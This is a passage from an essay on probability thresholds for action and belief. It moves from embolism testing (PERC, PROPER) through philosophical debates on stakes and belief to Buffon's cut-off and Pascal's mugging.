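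They then needed a quick way to recognise patients whose probability of embolism was below 1.8%. They selected eight of the 21 variables recorded for 3,148 patients at ten American hospitals to form the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria, or PERC. Patients pass if they are under 50, have a pulse below 100 and a blood oxygen saturation of at least 95%, and are not coughing up blood. They must also have no one-sided leg swelling, no earlier clot, no recent surgery or serious injury, and no oestrogen treatment. When the team tried the rule on 1,427 low-risk patients, 1.4% of those who passed had an embolism. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.5% to 3.0%, so the true figure could have been above the threshold.

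Kline and colleagues' 2008 study was large enough to narrow this range. They rounded the threshold to 2% and set out to show that even the top of the confidence interval was below it. At 12 hospitals in the United States and one in New Zealand, they enrolled 8,138 patients for whom a doctor had ordered a test for embolism. Before the results came back, the doctor recorded the eight PERC items and estimated the probability of an embolism as below 15%, between 15% and 40%, or above 40%. The patients had their tests as usual, and the researchers followed them for 45 days.

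About a fifth of the patients (1,666) passed the rule and had a doctor who put the probability below 15%. Fifteen of them had a clot in the lungs or a deep vein, and another died of end-stage cancer. These 16 patients were 1.0% of the group (confidence interval 0.6% to 1.6%), so combining the rule with the doctor's estimate met the target. The combination would have missed about one in forty of all the patients with clots. Of the 1,666 patients, 362 had a completely normal CT scan.

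This evidence was still indirect, because no doctor in the study had used the rule instead of a test. The rule is also less reliable where embolism is more common. Kline and colleagues calculated that, used without the doctor's own estimate, it would miss fewer than 1% only if fewer than 6% of the patients under investigation had clots. In Europe, the figure for embolism alone was above 20%. Two European studies found an embolism in 5.4% and 6.7% of patients who passed, and many European doctors were reluctant to use the rule. Freund and colleagues reply that both studies were retrospective and included patients whom doctors strongly suspected of having an embolism. The dispute was over how probable an embolism is in somebody who passes, not how probable it must be to justify testing.

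### The PROPER trial

Freund's team tested the rule in 14 French emergency departments in a randomised trial called PROPER. Each department used PERC for six months and gave usual care for another six, in random order, with a two-month gap between them. The trial included only patients whose doctors put the probability of an embolism below 15%. Under usual care, they all had a D-dimer test, then a CT scan if it was positive. During the PERC period, patients who passed the rule had no further tests, and the rest had the usual ones.

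The researchers counted clots that doctors initially missed but diagnosed within three months. They would accept PERC if it raised the proportion of missed clots by no more than 1.5 percentage points. They expected usual care to miss 1.5%, so this margin allowed a total of 3%, the upper limit of what earlier studies had found after a negative scan. The margin therefore came from the miss rate doctors already accepted from other tests, not from Pauker and Kassirer's method.

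*Effect of the Pulmonary Embolism Rule-Out Criteria on Subsequent Thromboembolic Events* (2018) reported that doctors missed one embolism among 962 patients in the PERC periods and none among 954 patients in the usual-care periods. The difference was 0.1 percentage points and could plausibly have been as large as 0.8, well inside the margin. The share of patients who had a CT scan fell from 23% to 13%, and the median stay was 36 minutes shorter. The 962 patients include people who failed the rule and had tests, so 0.1% is not the miss rate among those who passed. Still, finding only one missed embolism is good evidence that the rule is safe for patients like these.

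### Disputed costs

A break-even probability is only as accurate as the estimates of benefit and harm used to calculate it. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how to determine the threshold for treatment. The threshold depends on how ill the patient is and how much weight doctors and patients give to each risk.

The estimates for embolism are very uncertain. Freund and colleagues cite a 2011 calculation by David Newman and David Schriger of what would happen if doctors tested 10,000 patients who had passed the PERC rule. They would find 30 emboli but cause 73 adverse events, mostly kidney failure from the dye, and 36 would be fatal. On these figures, testing would kill more people than it saved even if all 30 patients with emboli would otherwise have died. However, the number of deaths from testing could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 69.

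The threshold varies widely across this range. Suppose that finding an embolism saves the patient's life 19% of the time, as in the earlier example. To make up for 36 deaths, 10,000 tests would have to find about 190 emboli, which gives a threshold of 1.9%. (The closeness to Kline's 1.8% is a coincidence.) With 4 deaths the threshold would be 0.2%, and with 69 it would be 3.6%. A doctor who cannot narrow the range still knows that she should test at 10% and not at 0.1%, but she cannot tell clearly from this method whether to test at 1%.

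The benefit of finding an embolism is also in doubt. Freund and colleagues report that the use of CT scans for embolism rose up to 15-fold in 15 years. Doctors diagnosed many more emboli, but deaths from embolism did not fall, which suggests that many of the additional clots were too small to matter. In the PROPER trial, doctors found an embolism at the first visit in 2.7% of patients with usual care and 1.5% with PERC, yet they found only one more later. The difference may be due to chance, but if it is real, some patients were not harmed by a clot that nobody found, and a threshold that assumes every clot needs treatment is too low.

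Some guideline panels ask their members directly for a threshold instead of estimating the costs of error, as *Application of GRADE* describes for cow's milk allergy. This is quicker, but a major advantage of the calculation is that readers who disagree with Kline's 1.8% can look for the estimate they think is wrong. If a panel member simply proposed 1.8%, readers wouldn't know what it was based on.

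*The threshold model revisited* makes the more technical criticism that the formulas assume the doctor's actions do not affect whether the patient has the disease. But doctors sometimes define a condition by the outcome they want to prevent, such as a heart attack within ten years. The outcome is then counted twice, once in the probability and once in the costs. The same problem arises with a precaution that makes a disaster less likely, such as rewiring a generator shed. In such cases, it is safer to multiply the loss by the reduction in its probability and compare the result with the price of the precaution.

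A break-even probability calculated for one decision can also be reused as a cut-off for another. *Ruling out Pulmonary Embolism in Patients with High Pretest Probability* examines whether a negative CT scan and a negative D-dimer test are enough to rule out an embolism in people whom doctors strongly suspected of having one. It sets the testing threshold at 1.8%, the figure that Kline's team had calculated for ordering a D-dimer test in the first place. Continuing to investigate somebody after a negative scan involves different tests with different harms, so the break-even probability may well be different.

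### Harm to one patient and benefit to another

Most people whose kidneys fail after a needless scan never had a clot, so they gain nothing when doctors find clots in others. The formula subtracts their harm from other people's benefit as if both belonged to the same person, and one may object that this is unfair to those harmed.

The best reply is that nobody knows beforehand which patients are which. At a credence of 0.5%, the scan in the example would raise the man's risk of death by about 1 in 1,000. If he cares only about survival, he should refuse it for his own sake, and so should every other patient in his position. The calculation then describes a gamble that each of them would choose, so it does not sacrifice one patient for another.

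This reply is weaker when patients differ. A 20-year-old has more time than a 49-year-old to develop cancer from the radiation, but both can pass the PERC rule, which depends on a single average threshold. The reply also fails when the costs fall on other people. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* allows money and lost opportunities to count as costs, and Freund and colleagues mention crowded emergency departments as a reason to test less. If a doctor withholds a test that would slightly benefit one patient so that others can be seen sooner, she is trading his interests against theirs, and the formula cannot determine whether that is fair. Planners often have to make such trades because a precaution may not protect the people who pay for it.

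### The thresholds doctors use

Kline and colleagues concluded that emergency doctors have a very low threshold for testing. The doctor put the probability of an embolism below 15% in two-thirds of cases, and thought another diagnosis was more likely in 80%. The tests for embolism were completely normal in 74% of patients.

Of the patients whose doctors put the probability of a clot below 15%, 3.0% had one. This is above the 2% threshold, so the method supports testing them if the doctor knows nothing else about them. It does not support testing those who also pass the PERC rule, of whom 0.9% had a clot. Testing them would be worthwhile only if finding a clot did at least 110 times as much good as testing a patient without one did harm. Some doctors who test these patients may believe this, while others may not have realised how low the probability was.

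Intuition may also cause doctors to depart from the calculated thresholds. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* describes intuitive thinking as reducing each option to a yes-or-no outcome and ignoring the test's accuracy. In this model, a doctor who feels that the harms of treatment greatly outweigh its benefits will require a higher probability than the formula gives before she treats without testing.

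Another explanation is that doctors count harm to themselves. *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism* describes doctors investigating patients even when convinced there is no embolism, and attributes this partly to legal pressure, especially in the United States. If a doctor includes the lawsuit she might face after a missed clot, B is larger and the threshold falls. Her calculation may be correct for her but wrong for her patient. However, a test is not excessive just because the doctor is convinced there is no embolism. If she still gives an embolism a 2% probability, she should order the scan in the example.

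## A toxic drug and whether belief should demand more when more is at stake

A doctor can order a scan without believing that her patient has a blood clot, because her threshold is for ordering the scan, not for believing in the clot. Some philosophers think that the seriousness of a possible mistake also affects what a person may accept as true. Richard Rudner argued for this in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), with two examples from quality control.

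### Rudner's drug and belt buckles

A chemist tests a sample from a batch of medicine to find out whether the batch contains a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient. An inspector tests a sample of machine-stamped belt buckles for defects. Neither can be certain about the rest of the batch, so each has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Rudner pointed out that we would demand stronger evidence from the chemist, because a mistake about the medicine could kill people.

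By the break-even formula, if releasing a toxic batch is 10,000 times as bad as destroying a safe one, the chemist should release the medicine only if the probability that it is toxic is below about 1 in 10,000. If selling defective buckles is only four times as bad as scrapping sound ones, the inspector can sell the batch if the probability that the buckles are defective is below 20%.

How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question, so Rudner concluded that scientists have to make value judgments whenever they accept or reject a hypothesis. Other writers had argued that values influence which problems scientists study, but critics could reply that this choice comes before the science begins, whereas accepting a hypothesis is part of the science. Rudner also quoted a statistics textbook that lists 5%, 1% and 0.3% as the usual significance levels, which limit how often a test raises a false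 alarm, and adds that there is "nothing sacred" about them. Researchers who use 5% out of habit are still deciding how much error to tolerate, and Rudner thought they would be more objective if they did so openly.

### Replies from Jeffrey and Levi

Rudner argued that the chemist still has to judge whether she has enough evidence even if she only reports the probability and lets somebody else decide what to do, because determining that the probability is 0.3% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 0.3%.

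Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, defended a more radical form of the reply. He held that scientists should assign probabilities and accept no hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The hypothesis that the batch is free of live virus doesn't specify whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, yet how bad a mistake would be depends on this. Suppose the probability of live virus is 0.3%, and a doctor could tolerate up to 0.01% for children and a vet up to 1% for monkeys. If the laboratory accepts the hypothesis, it misleads the doctor, and if it rejects the hypothesis, the vet goes without a vaccine he should use. Always applying the strictest standard would be wrong for every less demanding use. But if the laboratory reports 0.3%, the doctor and the vet can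 each make the right decision.

Jeffrey admitted that his view had great difficulties, and that Rudner's answer was among the weightiest. Nobody had a satisfactory theory of how strongly a given body of evidence supports a hypothesis, and physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without adding a probability. For cases where statisticians think no probability is justified, Abraham Wald proposed choosing the rule whose worst result is least bad. Jeffrey called this "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", although he thought it was sometimes appropriate and that someone still needed to explain when. Wald's proposal would give planners no threshold, because they would have to take every precaution that cost less than the disaster it prevented, however improbable the disaster was.

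Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who give advice, partly on practical grounds to do with the form in which they have to report their results. For example, if a ministry wants every risk rated low, medium or high, a chemist has to decide which word fits a 0.3% risk, and her choice may determine whether the ministry acts.

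Isaac Levi looked for a position between Rudner's and Jeffrey's. In *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1984, first published in 1960), he argued that scientists can and should accept hypotheses, but without letting their own preferences and values affect the result. Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, explains that Levi separated accepting a hypothesis from acting on it. On Levi's view, someone can accept a hypothesis with no practical purpose in mind, and therefore without considering how much harm a mistake would do.

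Audi applies this to Rudner's drug, arguing that a scientist may accept a hypothesis before she is ready to rely on it. She may accept that the drug is not toxic, plan to test it further and still oppose its general use. If she were dying and had no alternative, she would presumably take it herself.

This seems right about scientists, but it does not say what their threshold should be. Audi notes that Levi's first paper did not settle whether the rules of scientific inference require every investigator to use the same minimum probability. Even a shared minimum would not determine when a manufacturer should sell the drug. On all three views, that decision depends on the harm a mistake would cause. The dispute is only about whether that harm also matters in the laboratory.

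### A board over a ditch or a chasm

In *Belief*, MacFarlane (2023) gives an example in which the stakes change but the evidence does not. Sam's lunch is on the far side of a shallow ditch, and he can reach it by walking across a narrow board. In a second version, the board crosses a chasm 100 metres deep. Sam is not afraid of heights, so he is no more likely to fall. MacFarlane assigns a utility of 1 to getting across and having lunch, and −1 to staying put. Falling has a utility of −1 in the ditch and −1,000 in the chasm.

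If Sam's credence in getting across is 0.99, the expected utilities of crossing are

ditch: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98

chasm: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −9.01

Staying put is worth −1 in both versions, so he should cross the ditch but not the chasm. To find the credence c at which crossing the chasm becomes rational, set its expected utility above −1:

c − 1,000 × (1 − c) > −1

1,001 × c > 999

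c > 999/1,001 ≈ 0.998

Sam may therefore treat the hypothesis of falling into the chasm as false only if its probability is below about 0.2%. MacFarlane also considers a credence of 0.999, at which crossing is worth −0.001 and Sam should cross.

Explaining the difference requires considering how likely Sam is to fall. At the chasm, he also believes that a fall would seriously hurt him, but MacFarlane argues that this belief isn't enough to make crossing irrational, because Sam could hold it and still reasonably cross if the board had guardrails or if he were extremely sure of his balance.

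By the same calculation, Sam should try to cross the ditch if his credence that he will get across is anything above zero, because falling in is no worse than going without lunch. He should try even at a credence of 0.1, when he would expect to fall in. He can therefore have good reason to act as if he will get across when it would be absurd for him to believe it.

### Practical thresholds and the size of the stake

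The American philosopher Dustin Locke has proposed a practical threshold for rational belief. Roughly, it is rational to believe p when one's rational credence in p is high enough to justify relying on p in practical reasoning. If Sam assumed that he would get across the chasm, he would go. He may rely on that assumption if his credence is 0.999, because he would make the same choice after taking the risk into account, but not if it is 0.99, because he would then choose differently.

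A practical threshold is less arbitrary than a number such as 0.95 because it comes from the decision. But the ditch example shows that a single decision can't be the whole test of belief, or Sam could believe almost anything that would do little harm if it were wrong. The test must cover a wider range of decisions, and someone has to specify which ones.

Wheeler claims that, as in the doctor's case, the threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, so it need not rise when more is at stake. If every utility in Sam's case were ten times as large, falling into the chasm would be worth −10,000, lunch 10 and staying put −10, and he would still need a credence of 999/1,001. Jeffrey likewise notes that multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number leaves a decision unchanged.

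Suppose a flood would do €1 million of damage to a village, and a barrier costing €10,000 would prevent all of it. If money measures what the villagers care about, they should build the barrier when the probability of the flood is above 1%. For a city where the flood would do €1 billion of damage and the barrier would cost €10 million, the threshold is also 1%. A larger disaster lowers the threshold only when the cost of prevention grows more slowly than the damage, which is often true of catastrophes.

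However, money is an imperfect measure of utility. In another of Jeffrey's examples, a man thinks it four times as likely as not that the ice on a lake is thick enough for skating. It makes sense for him to bet $1 to win $1 on this, but if he is of moderate means, it doesn't make sense to bet $1,000 to win $1,000, even though the ratio is the same. Losing his savings would hurt him more than doubling them would help. Wheeler's claim holds for utilities, so a planner who works in euros can follow it only while the sums are small compared with what she has.

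### What the stakes change

The consequences of being wrong may decide whether Sam should cross, but it is less clear whether they change what he believes. Many philosophers think that practical stakes can affect whether a person knows something, an idea called pragmatic encroachment. *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment* (Ross and Schroeder, 2011) illustrates it with three sandwiches. Hannah tells Sarah that she has put peanut butter on the left of the fridge, tuna in the middle and almond butter on the right. When a friend with no allergies asks for almond butter, Sarah points to the sandwich on the right. Her nephew Algernon would slightly prefer almond butter to tuna, but peanuts could kill him. Sarah can recognise the tuna by sight but can't tell the other two apart, so she gives him the tuna.

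Her evidence is the same in both cases, yet people tend to say that she knows which sandwich is almond butter when she serves her friend but not when she serves Algernon. One explanation is that a person knows p only if they could rationally act as if p were true. Ross and Schroeder assume this principle for the sake of argument and ask what would make it true.

Some philosophers answer that belief is a credence above a threshold that depends on the decisions a person faces. As Ross and Schroeder report, Brian Weatherson's early view was that someone believes p when learning p would not change any of her preferences between the relevant actions. Dorit Ganson requires a willingness to act as if p in all or most circumstances. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath require enough credence for p to be one's reason for every relevant action, although some of their remarks fit a different account. On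 views like these, when Algernon arrives, Sarah stops believing that the sandwich on the right is almond butter, even if her credence stays at 0.995.

Gao's *Credal sensitivism* describes a second account, in which belief varies with context because people's degrees of confidence do. One version requires certainty for belief, and the other only a credence above a threshold. Sarah would become less confident about the sandwich when she remembered the allergy. That may be a fair description of how people react, but it would be a bad rule for planning. Suppose that long experience with the board gives Sam a credence of 0.999 that it will hold. He should cross the chasm. If he lowers his credence to 0.99 because a fall would be so bad, he stays at home, and so counts the badness of the fall twice, first in the probability and again in the utility.

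Ross and Schroeder prefer a third account, on which believing something is at least partly having a default habit of treating it as true when reasoning. A person sets the habit aside when the consequences of a mistake are particularly salient. Sarah can therefore still believe that the sandwich on the right is almond butter without relying on that belief when she feeds her nephew.

Weatherson has since changed his mind. In *Knowledge* (2024), he says he was wrong to identify belief with something computed from the outputs of deliberation, and should have looked at the inputs instead. This brings him closer to Ross and Schroeder, because his account now focuses on what a person takes for granted when she starts to deliberate. In another chapter, *Rationality*, he argues that someone can rationally have a credence of 1 in a proposition without believing it, which would refute the Lockean thesis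 at any threshold.

A case that MacFarlane takes from David Owens helps to choose between these accounts. A woman is ashamed that her ancestors grew rich from slavery, which she has always heard from several sources. Someone offers her a bet that pays $1 if this is true and costs her $100 if it is false. She should accept only if her credence is above 100/101, or about 0.99. Owens and MacFarlane think that she can rationally decline and still be ashamed. But she can't be ashamed of something she doesn't believe, so she must still believe it. If the threshold for belief rose with the stakes, the offer would have ended both her belief and her shame. Defenders of a rising threshold cannot easily dismiss the bet as irrelevant, since she actually faces the choice. The default habit fits the case better, because she can set her belief aside for the bet and keep it for everything else.

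None of this is settled. Wimmer (2021) denies that belief always involves a disposition to reason in a certain way. Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, also let practical factors shift a kind of threshold for belief, though not in the way that defenders of encroachment propose. In one case they discuss, a recovering alcoholic comes home smelling of wine that someone else spilled on his sleeve, and his wife thinks he has been drinking. Her belief hurts him even if she never acts on it. A belief about a flood cannot wrong the flood, so a planner can ignore costs of this kind and consider only the harm of acting on a false assumption.

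The default-habit account is also the most useful one for her because, like acceptance, it keeps her credence separate from her planning assumption.

### Whether belief is idle

MacFarlane objects that if credences and utilities determine what a person believes, belief has no independent role. Robert Stalnaker had asked why we should give high probabilities "the honorific title 'believed'" when decision theory already explains how every probability should guide action. The same objection applies to planning assumptions. A planner needs to know how bad the possible errors would be to calculate the threshold below which she may ignore a hazard, and she needs at least a rough probability to tell whether the hazard falls below it. With that information she can choose the best option directly, so she gains nothing by also calling the hazard hypothesis false.

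The objection is hard to answer if she recalculates the threshold for every decision. To check that an assumption will not change her choice, she has to work out the choice both with and without the assumption, which is more work than doing it once.

Ross and Schroeder reply that nobody can reason about every possibility. They describe Renzo, who has twenty minutes to return a DVD. The express train costs $3 and will get him to the shop in time. Another train costs $2 but has a 50% chance of missing his stop, which would add a $5 fine. On average the cheaper train would cost him $4.50, so he takes the express. He doesn't consider that the fares may have changed or that someone may rob him on the way. If he considered everything that could happen, the shop would close before he had decided.

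He can't begin by reasoning about which possibilities to ignore, either. That reasoning would also have to ignore some possibilities, and he would need earlier reasoning to justify ignoring them. If he refused to ignore anything at the first step, that step would be as unmanageable as the original problem. Ross and Schroeder conclude that people must treat some uncertain things as true automatically. They also think that something must be able to interrupt this habit, because otherwise Sarah would hand Algernon the sandwich on the right.

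This is a good defence of having assumptions, but it relies heavily on something prompting people to reconsider them. Sarah remembers the allergy because her nephew is standing in front of her, but a planner whose mistake would harm strangers in thirty years may never feel any alarm, however great the harm. If her limited capacity to reason excuses her from thinking about a hazard all the time, she needs a reminder that does not depend on her noticing the danger herself.

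### Vigilance and its cost

A common answer is that a person can rely on an assumption while staying alert for signs that it has become dangerous. MacFarlane doubts that this saves any effort. If Sam discovers that the ditch is much deeper than he thought, he should realize that his assumption has become dangerous. But MacFarlane thinks Sam would presumably realize this by recalculating expected utility, which requires him to have kept track of his credences and utilities all along. He compares Sam to a parent who lets her teenager drive for the first time but still has to watch the road as carefully as if she were driving.

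Robert Nozick suggested that people reason from their beliefs until the stakes rise, then turn to probabilities. MacFarlane replies that the stakes depend on probabilities. For example, falling into the chasm is less bad if Sam has a 99% chance of surviving than if he has a 50% chance.

He is right that somebody has to do the calculation, but the person who keeps watch need not be the one to do it, and nobody has to repeat it each time. Suppose a factory buys glycerine in drums and uses it in hand cream. The chief chemist thinks 1 drum in 10,000 contains a toxic solvent. A contaminated drum would lead to a €20,000 recall, and a test that always detects the solvent costs €50. The expected loss from leaving a drum untested is only €2, so she tells her staff to assume the glycerine is pure.

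She can also work out that this would become a mistake if the expected loss rose 25-fold, from €2 to €50. That would happen if 1 drum in 400 were contaminated, if a contaminated drum cost €500,000, or if smaller changes combined, such as a fivefold rise in both the probability and the loss. A test costing less than €2 would also change the answer.

If the factory then starts to make cough syrup for children, a contaminated drum could kill several of them. Valuing this loss at €50 million gives an expected loss of €5,000 a drum, a hundred times the price of the test. The solvent is no more likely to be in a drum than before. A warehouse clerk can still recognise that something has changed if the chemist has told him to test any drum that will go into something people swallow. He needs no credences or utilities to follow this rule. It takes much less work than the parent does in MacFarlane's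 comparison, because the clerk only has to answer a question on a form instead of making a constant judgement.

Such a rule covers only the changes she foresaw. If the factory moves to a cheaper supplier, the probability of contamination may rise a hundredfold while the form still has questions only about the product. She could add a question about the supplier, but no list will be complete, so it makes sense to repeat the whole calculation at fixed intervals, and more often where a mistake would be hard to reverse.

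### When to reopen an assumption

For a single decision like the chemist's, the rule for reopening an assumption is fairly exact. She must reopen it when the probability of the hazard, the loss it would cause and the price of preventing it may together have changed by more than her margin. With a margin of 25, she can ignore a lot of new information. If the expected loss had been €45, a rise of little more than a tenth would have required her to reopen the assumption.

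The burden of prevention is the easiest of these to forget, because it can change while the hazard stays the same. An assumption that was reasonable when no good precaution existed can become reckless once one becomes available. Suppose that Sam's credence in getting across the chasm is 0.999, so that crossing is better than staying put. He then learns of a safe footbridge a short walk away. Taking it would make lunch slightly late, which has a utility of 0.9. Crossing by the board has an expected utility of −0.001, so he should now take the bridge, although neither the board nor the chasm has changed.

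Assumptions also need re-examining when somebody uses them for a new kind of decision. MacFarlane quotes the economist John Harsanyi's example of a man who has for years taken it as practically certain that his neighbour owns the house next door. His evidence was inconclusive, but little depended on whether he was right. If he now considers buying the house, he needs better evidence, since he might otherwise pay a large sum to somebody who has no right to sell it. The county archive made this kind of mistake when it moved its oldest charters downstairs, relying on an assumption of a dry floor that it had made for shelving.

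MacFarlane's own answer to the charge that belief is idle also matters to planners who work with other people. He says that beliefs keep track of what people will accept as reasons, and that people need reasons mainly to coordinate with one another. Like the archive's architect and conservator, the factory's staff can share a premise such as "the glycerine is pure" without agreeing on its probability.

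On this view, a shared assumption is useful even to a chemist who could calculate everything herself, but she can't revise it privately. If she begins to doubt the glycerine and only adjusts her own credence, the warehouse will keep sending out untested drums. She has to tell the others that they may no longer rely on the assumption. They also need a way to challenge it when they see something she has missed, such as an unfamiliar label on a drum.

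## Buffon's healthy man and a fixed probability that counts as zero

The factory's assumption about its glycerine stays safe only if somebody repeats the chemist's calculation when the product or the supplier changes. The chemist could avoid this work by deciding once and for all to treat any hazard with a probability below 1 in 10,000 as if it could not happen, however much harm it would do. Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, a French naturalist, proposed this number in 1777 in an essay on how to measure uncertain things. *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon’s ‘Essays on Moral Arithmetic’* (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010) provides an English translation of the essay.

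### From moral certainty to Buffon's number

The idea that people can be certain enough to act is much older. *The History of Moral Certainty as the Pre-History of Typicality* (Hubert, 2023) traces the term "moral certainty" to Jean Gerson (1363–1429), a Paris theologian who worried about Christians who were anxious about sinning. Gerson gave no number for this certainty, but told them that once they had examined their conscience and taken good advice, they should act against any slight doubt that remained.

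In *Ars Conjectandi* (1713), Jacob Bernoulli called something morally certain if its probability is so close to complete certainty that nobody can perceive the difference, and gave 999/1000 as an example. Something with a probability of 1/1000 is then morally impossible. He did not claim that this was the right figure, and wanted magistrates to settle whether courts should require 99/100 or 999/1000, so that a judge would have a fixed point of reference and could not favour one side.

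His nephew Nicolaus Bernoulli applied the idea to a gambling puzzle now known as the St Petersburg game. Somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 1 écu if heads comes on the first toss, 2 if on the second, 4 if on the third, and so on. Each possible prize adds half an écu to the expected winnings, and the number of possible prizes is unlimited, so the expected winnings are infinite. Yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. In a 1714 letter quoted in Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting*, Nicolaus wrote that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and assumed to be zero".

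Buffon based his cut-off on the fear of death. He reasoned that nothing affects people more, so a chance of death too small to frighten anyone is too small to matter anywhere else. His mortality tables put the odds against a man of 56 dying within a day at 10,189 to 1. Buffon argued that a man of that age has all his reason and experience, and that if he is well he does not fear dying so soon. He concluded that any probability no larger than this "must be regarded as zero", for hopes as well as fears.

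In the St Petersburg game, a cut-off of 1 in 10,000 leaves 13 possible prizes, which makes the game worth 6.5 écus. Lowering the cut-off to 1 in 100,000 would raise the value only to 8 écus, so the exact cut-off makes little difference in this game. Buffon also had a child play about 2,000 games, and the average prize was 4.91 écus.

In *Absent*, Diderot applied Buffon's principle to deciding when to presume a missing man dead. In the nineteenth century Antoine Augustin Cournot linked very small probabilities to physical impossibility, and in the twentieth Émile Borel suggested treating probabilities below one in a million as zero in human affairs.

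### Whether indifference is a good guide

Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, approved of Buffon's method but thought his threshold of 1 in 10,000 was too high. He pointed out in 1762 that people who are already ill do fear death. Mortality tables include them, so a healthy man's risk is lower than the tables suggest, and Bernoulli proposed 1 in 100,000. Buffon conceded that the odds for a healthy man might be a little longer than 10,000 to 1, but thought the difference changed none of his main conclusions. However, a planner would treat a hazard of 1 in 50,000 as zero under Buffon's threshold but not under Bernoulli's.

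Buffon's choice of a day matters even more, and nothing in his argument justifies choosing a day over an hour. At Buffon's odds, the man's chance of dying within the hour is about 1 in 245,000. He does not fear that either, so the same reasoning would support using that figure as the cut-off. His chance of dying within the year is about 3.5%, which may well worry him enough to make a will.

The historian Edward Gibbon, in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings*, agreed that people disregard the chance of dying within a day, but he attributed their courage to thoughtlessness. He asked whether we would be "perfectly easy" if a public lottery were about to choose an immediate victim and our name were on one of the 10,000 tickets. The probability is the same as Buffon's, but the lottery makes us think about it. People might be uneasy partly because such a lottery is cruel, which would make their unease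 a poor measure of the risk too. Still, if the same probability can leave people calm or frightened depending on how they encounter it, their calm is not evidence that they may ignore it.

Buffon himself considered the objection that a man who agrees to look after a friend's money writes a note about it the same day, as if he might die in the night. Buffon replied that the man does this out of honesty and for the owner's peace of mind, not out of fear. But the note could not reassure the owner unless there were some chance that the man would die. The break-even formula implies that the note is worth writing because it takes almost no effort.

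Another objection was that people start to hope at lower probabilities than they start to fear, so one number cannot measure both. Buffon answered that he was measuring the reasons for these feelings, not the feelings themselves. This answer fits poorly with his method, because he had found his number by asking what a man of 56 does in fact fear. His remedy for gamblers has a similar difficulty. If a man buys one ticket every day in a lottery with one prize and 10,000 blanks, Buffon would bet him at even odds that he will die before he wins. The bet is roughly fair because the man's daily chances of dying and winning are about equal, but if both chances were zero, Buffon could not use them to set odds.

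The textbook *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables* reports that the philosopher Condorcet estimated the fraction differently and got a very different result. It calls the fraction arbitrary but says each man may still find it useful to work out what risk his own temperament lets him disregard. That is reasonable advice for someone whose own life is at stake, but a planner who follows it exposes other people to risks that she disregards because of her own temperament.

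### Stakes without limit

A fixed cut-off still has defenders because the break-even probability falls towards zero as the harm that a precaution would prevent grows. Suppose a village council can save €10,000 by reopening an old well, but an anonymous letter claims that this would release a plague and kill a million people. If the council values a life at €5 million, it should reopen the well only if the probability that the letter is true is below about 2 in a billion. If the writer changes "million" to "billion", the threshold falls to about 2 in a trillion.

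This is a version of Pascal's mugging. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2009 telling, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for the ten livres in his wallet and promises to bring back more the next day. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that he will. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the amount, which makes the expected return 20 livres. If Pascal lowers his credence, the mugger can raise his offer again. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* observes that it doesn't matter how low the probability is if somebody can always name a large enough payoff.

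Fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than a certain modest good. A planner who is fanatical about hazards would give up any certain benefit to avoid a tiny chance of a large enough disaster, so whoever described the most extreme disaster would control her plans.

Perhaps Pascal's credence should fall as fast as the offer rises. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* discusses a "leverage prior", under which the probability that a person can affect a given number of people falls as that number grows. This deals with the mugger, but it also means that seemingly persuasive evidence should often fail to convince. An astronomer who sees an asteroid heading for Earth would have to start from odds of billions to one against being able to save everybody, and might have to doubt what she sees through her telescope.

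The council could also reply that keeping the well shut might release a plague, and that the two stories cancel out. They cancel out only if they are almost equally probable. With a billion lives at stake, a difference of more than 2 in a trillion would decide the matter, and nobody can estimate probabilities that accurately. Counting only people now alive would limit how many lives the writer could claim are at stake, but with eight billion lives the threshold would still be about 1 in 4 trillion.

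In *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), Nicholas Smith defended ignoring such probabilities, arguing that decision-making is a practical activity and so cannot require unlimited precision. He held that for any decision there is some probability below which a rational person need not consider an outcome. Bradley Monton revived the idea in 2019 and named it Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli. Wikipedia quotes his rule that small probabilities "should be discounted down to zero before maximizing expected utility". Monton's main reason was that people who always maximise expected utility would needlessly ruin themselves in the St Petersburg game or at the hands of a mugger.

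A cut-off of 1 in 10 million lets the council reopen its well, but it would also make the council ignore a 1 in 20 million chance of a meteorite hitting a chemical store, even if that estimate came from good records and thousands of people lived nearby. The two numbers may be equally small, but only the letter's is a guess. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* draws a similar distinction between rounding down low objective chances and rounding down low credences that reflect uncertainty about how the world is. The argument from muggers supports the second practice more, and does not support a rule based only on the size of the number.

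### One hazard divided into a hundred

Suppose a dam above a town has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing next year. An engineer who uses Buffon's cut-off of 1 in 10,000 will plan for this. She then receives a report that divides the dam into a hundred sections and gives each a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing. If she applies the cut-off to each section, she treats all hundred hazards as false and concludes that the dam is safe. Unlike the leader of the Antarctic station, who dropped fifty different hazards, she has dropped a single hazard because the report divided it into parts.

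Dividing up time has the same effect. *Pascal's mugging* notes that a 1 in 100 risk of an existential catastrophe per century is also a risk of 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. If the cut-off is between these figures, whether to ignore the risk depends on the unit of time.

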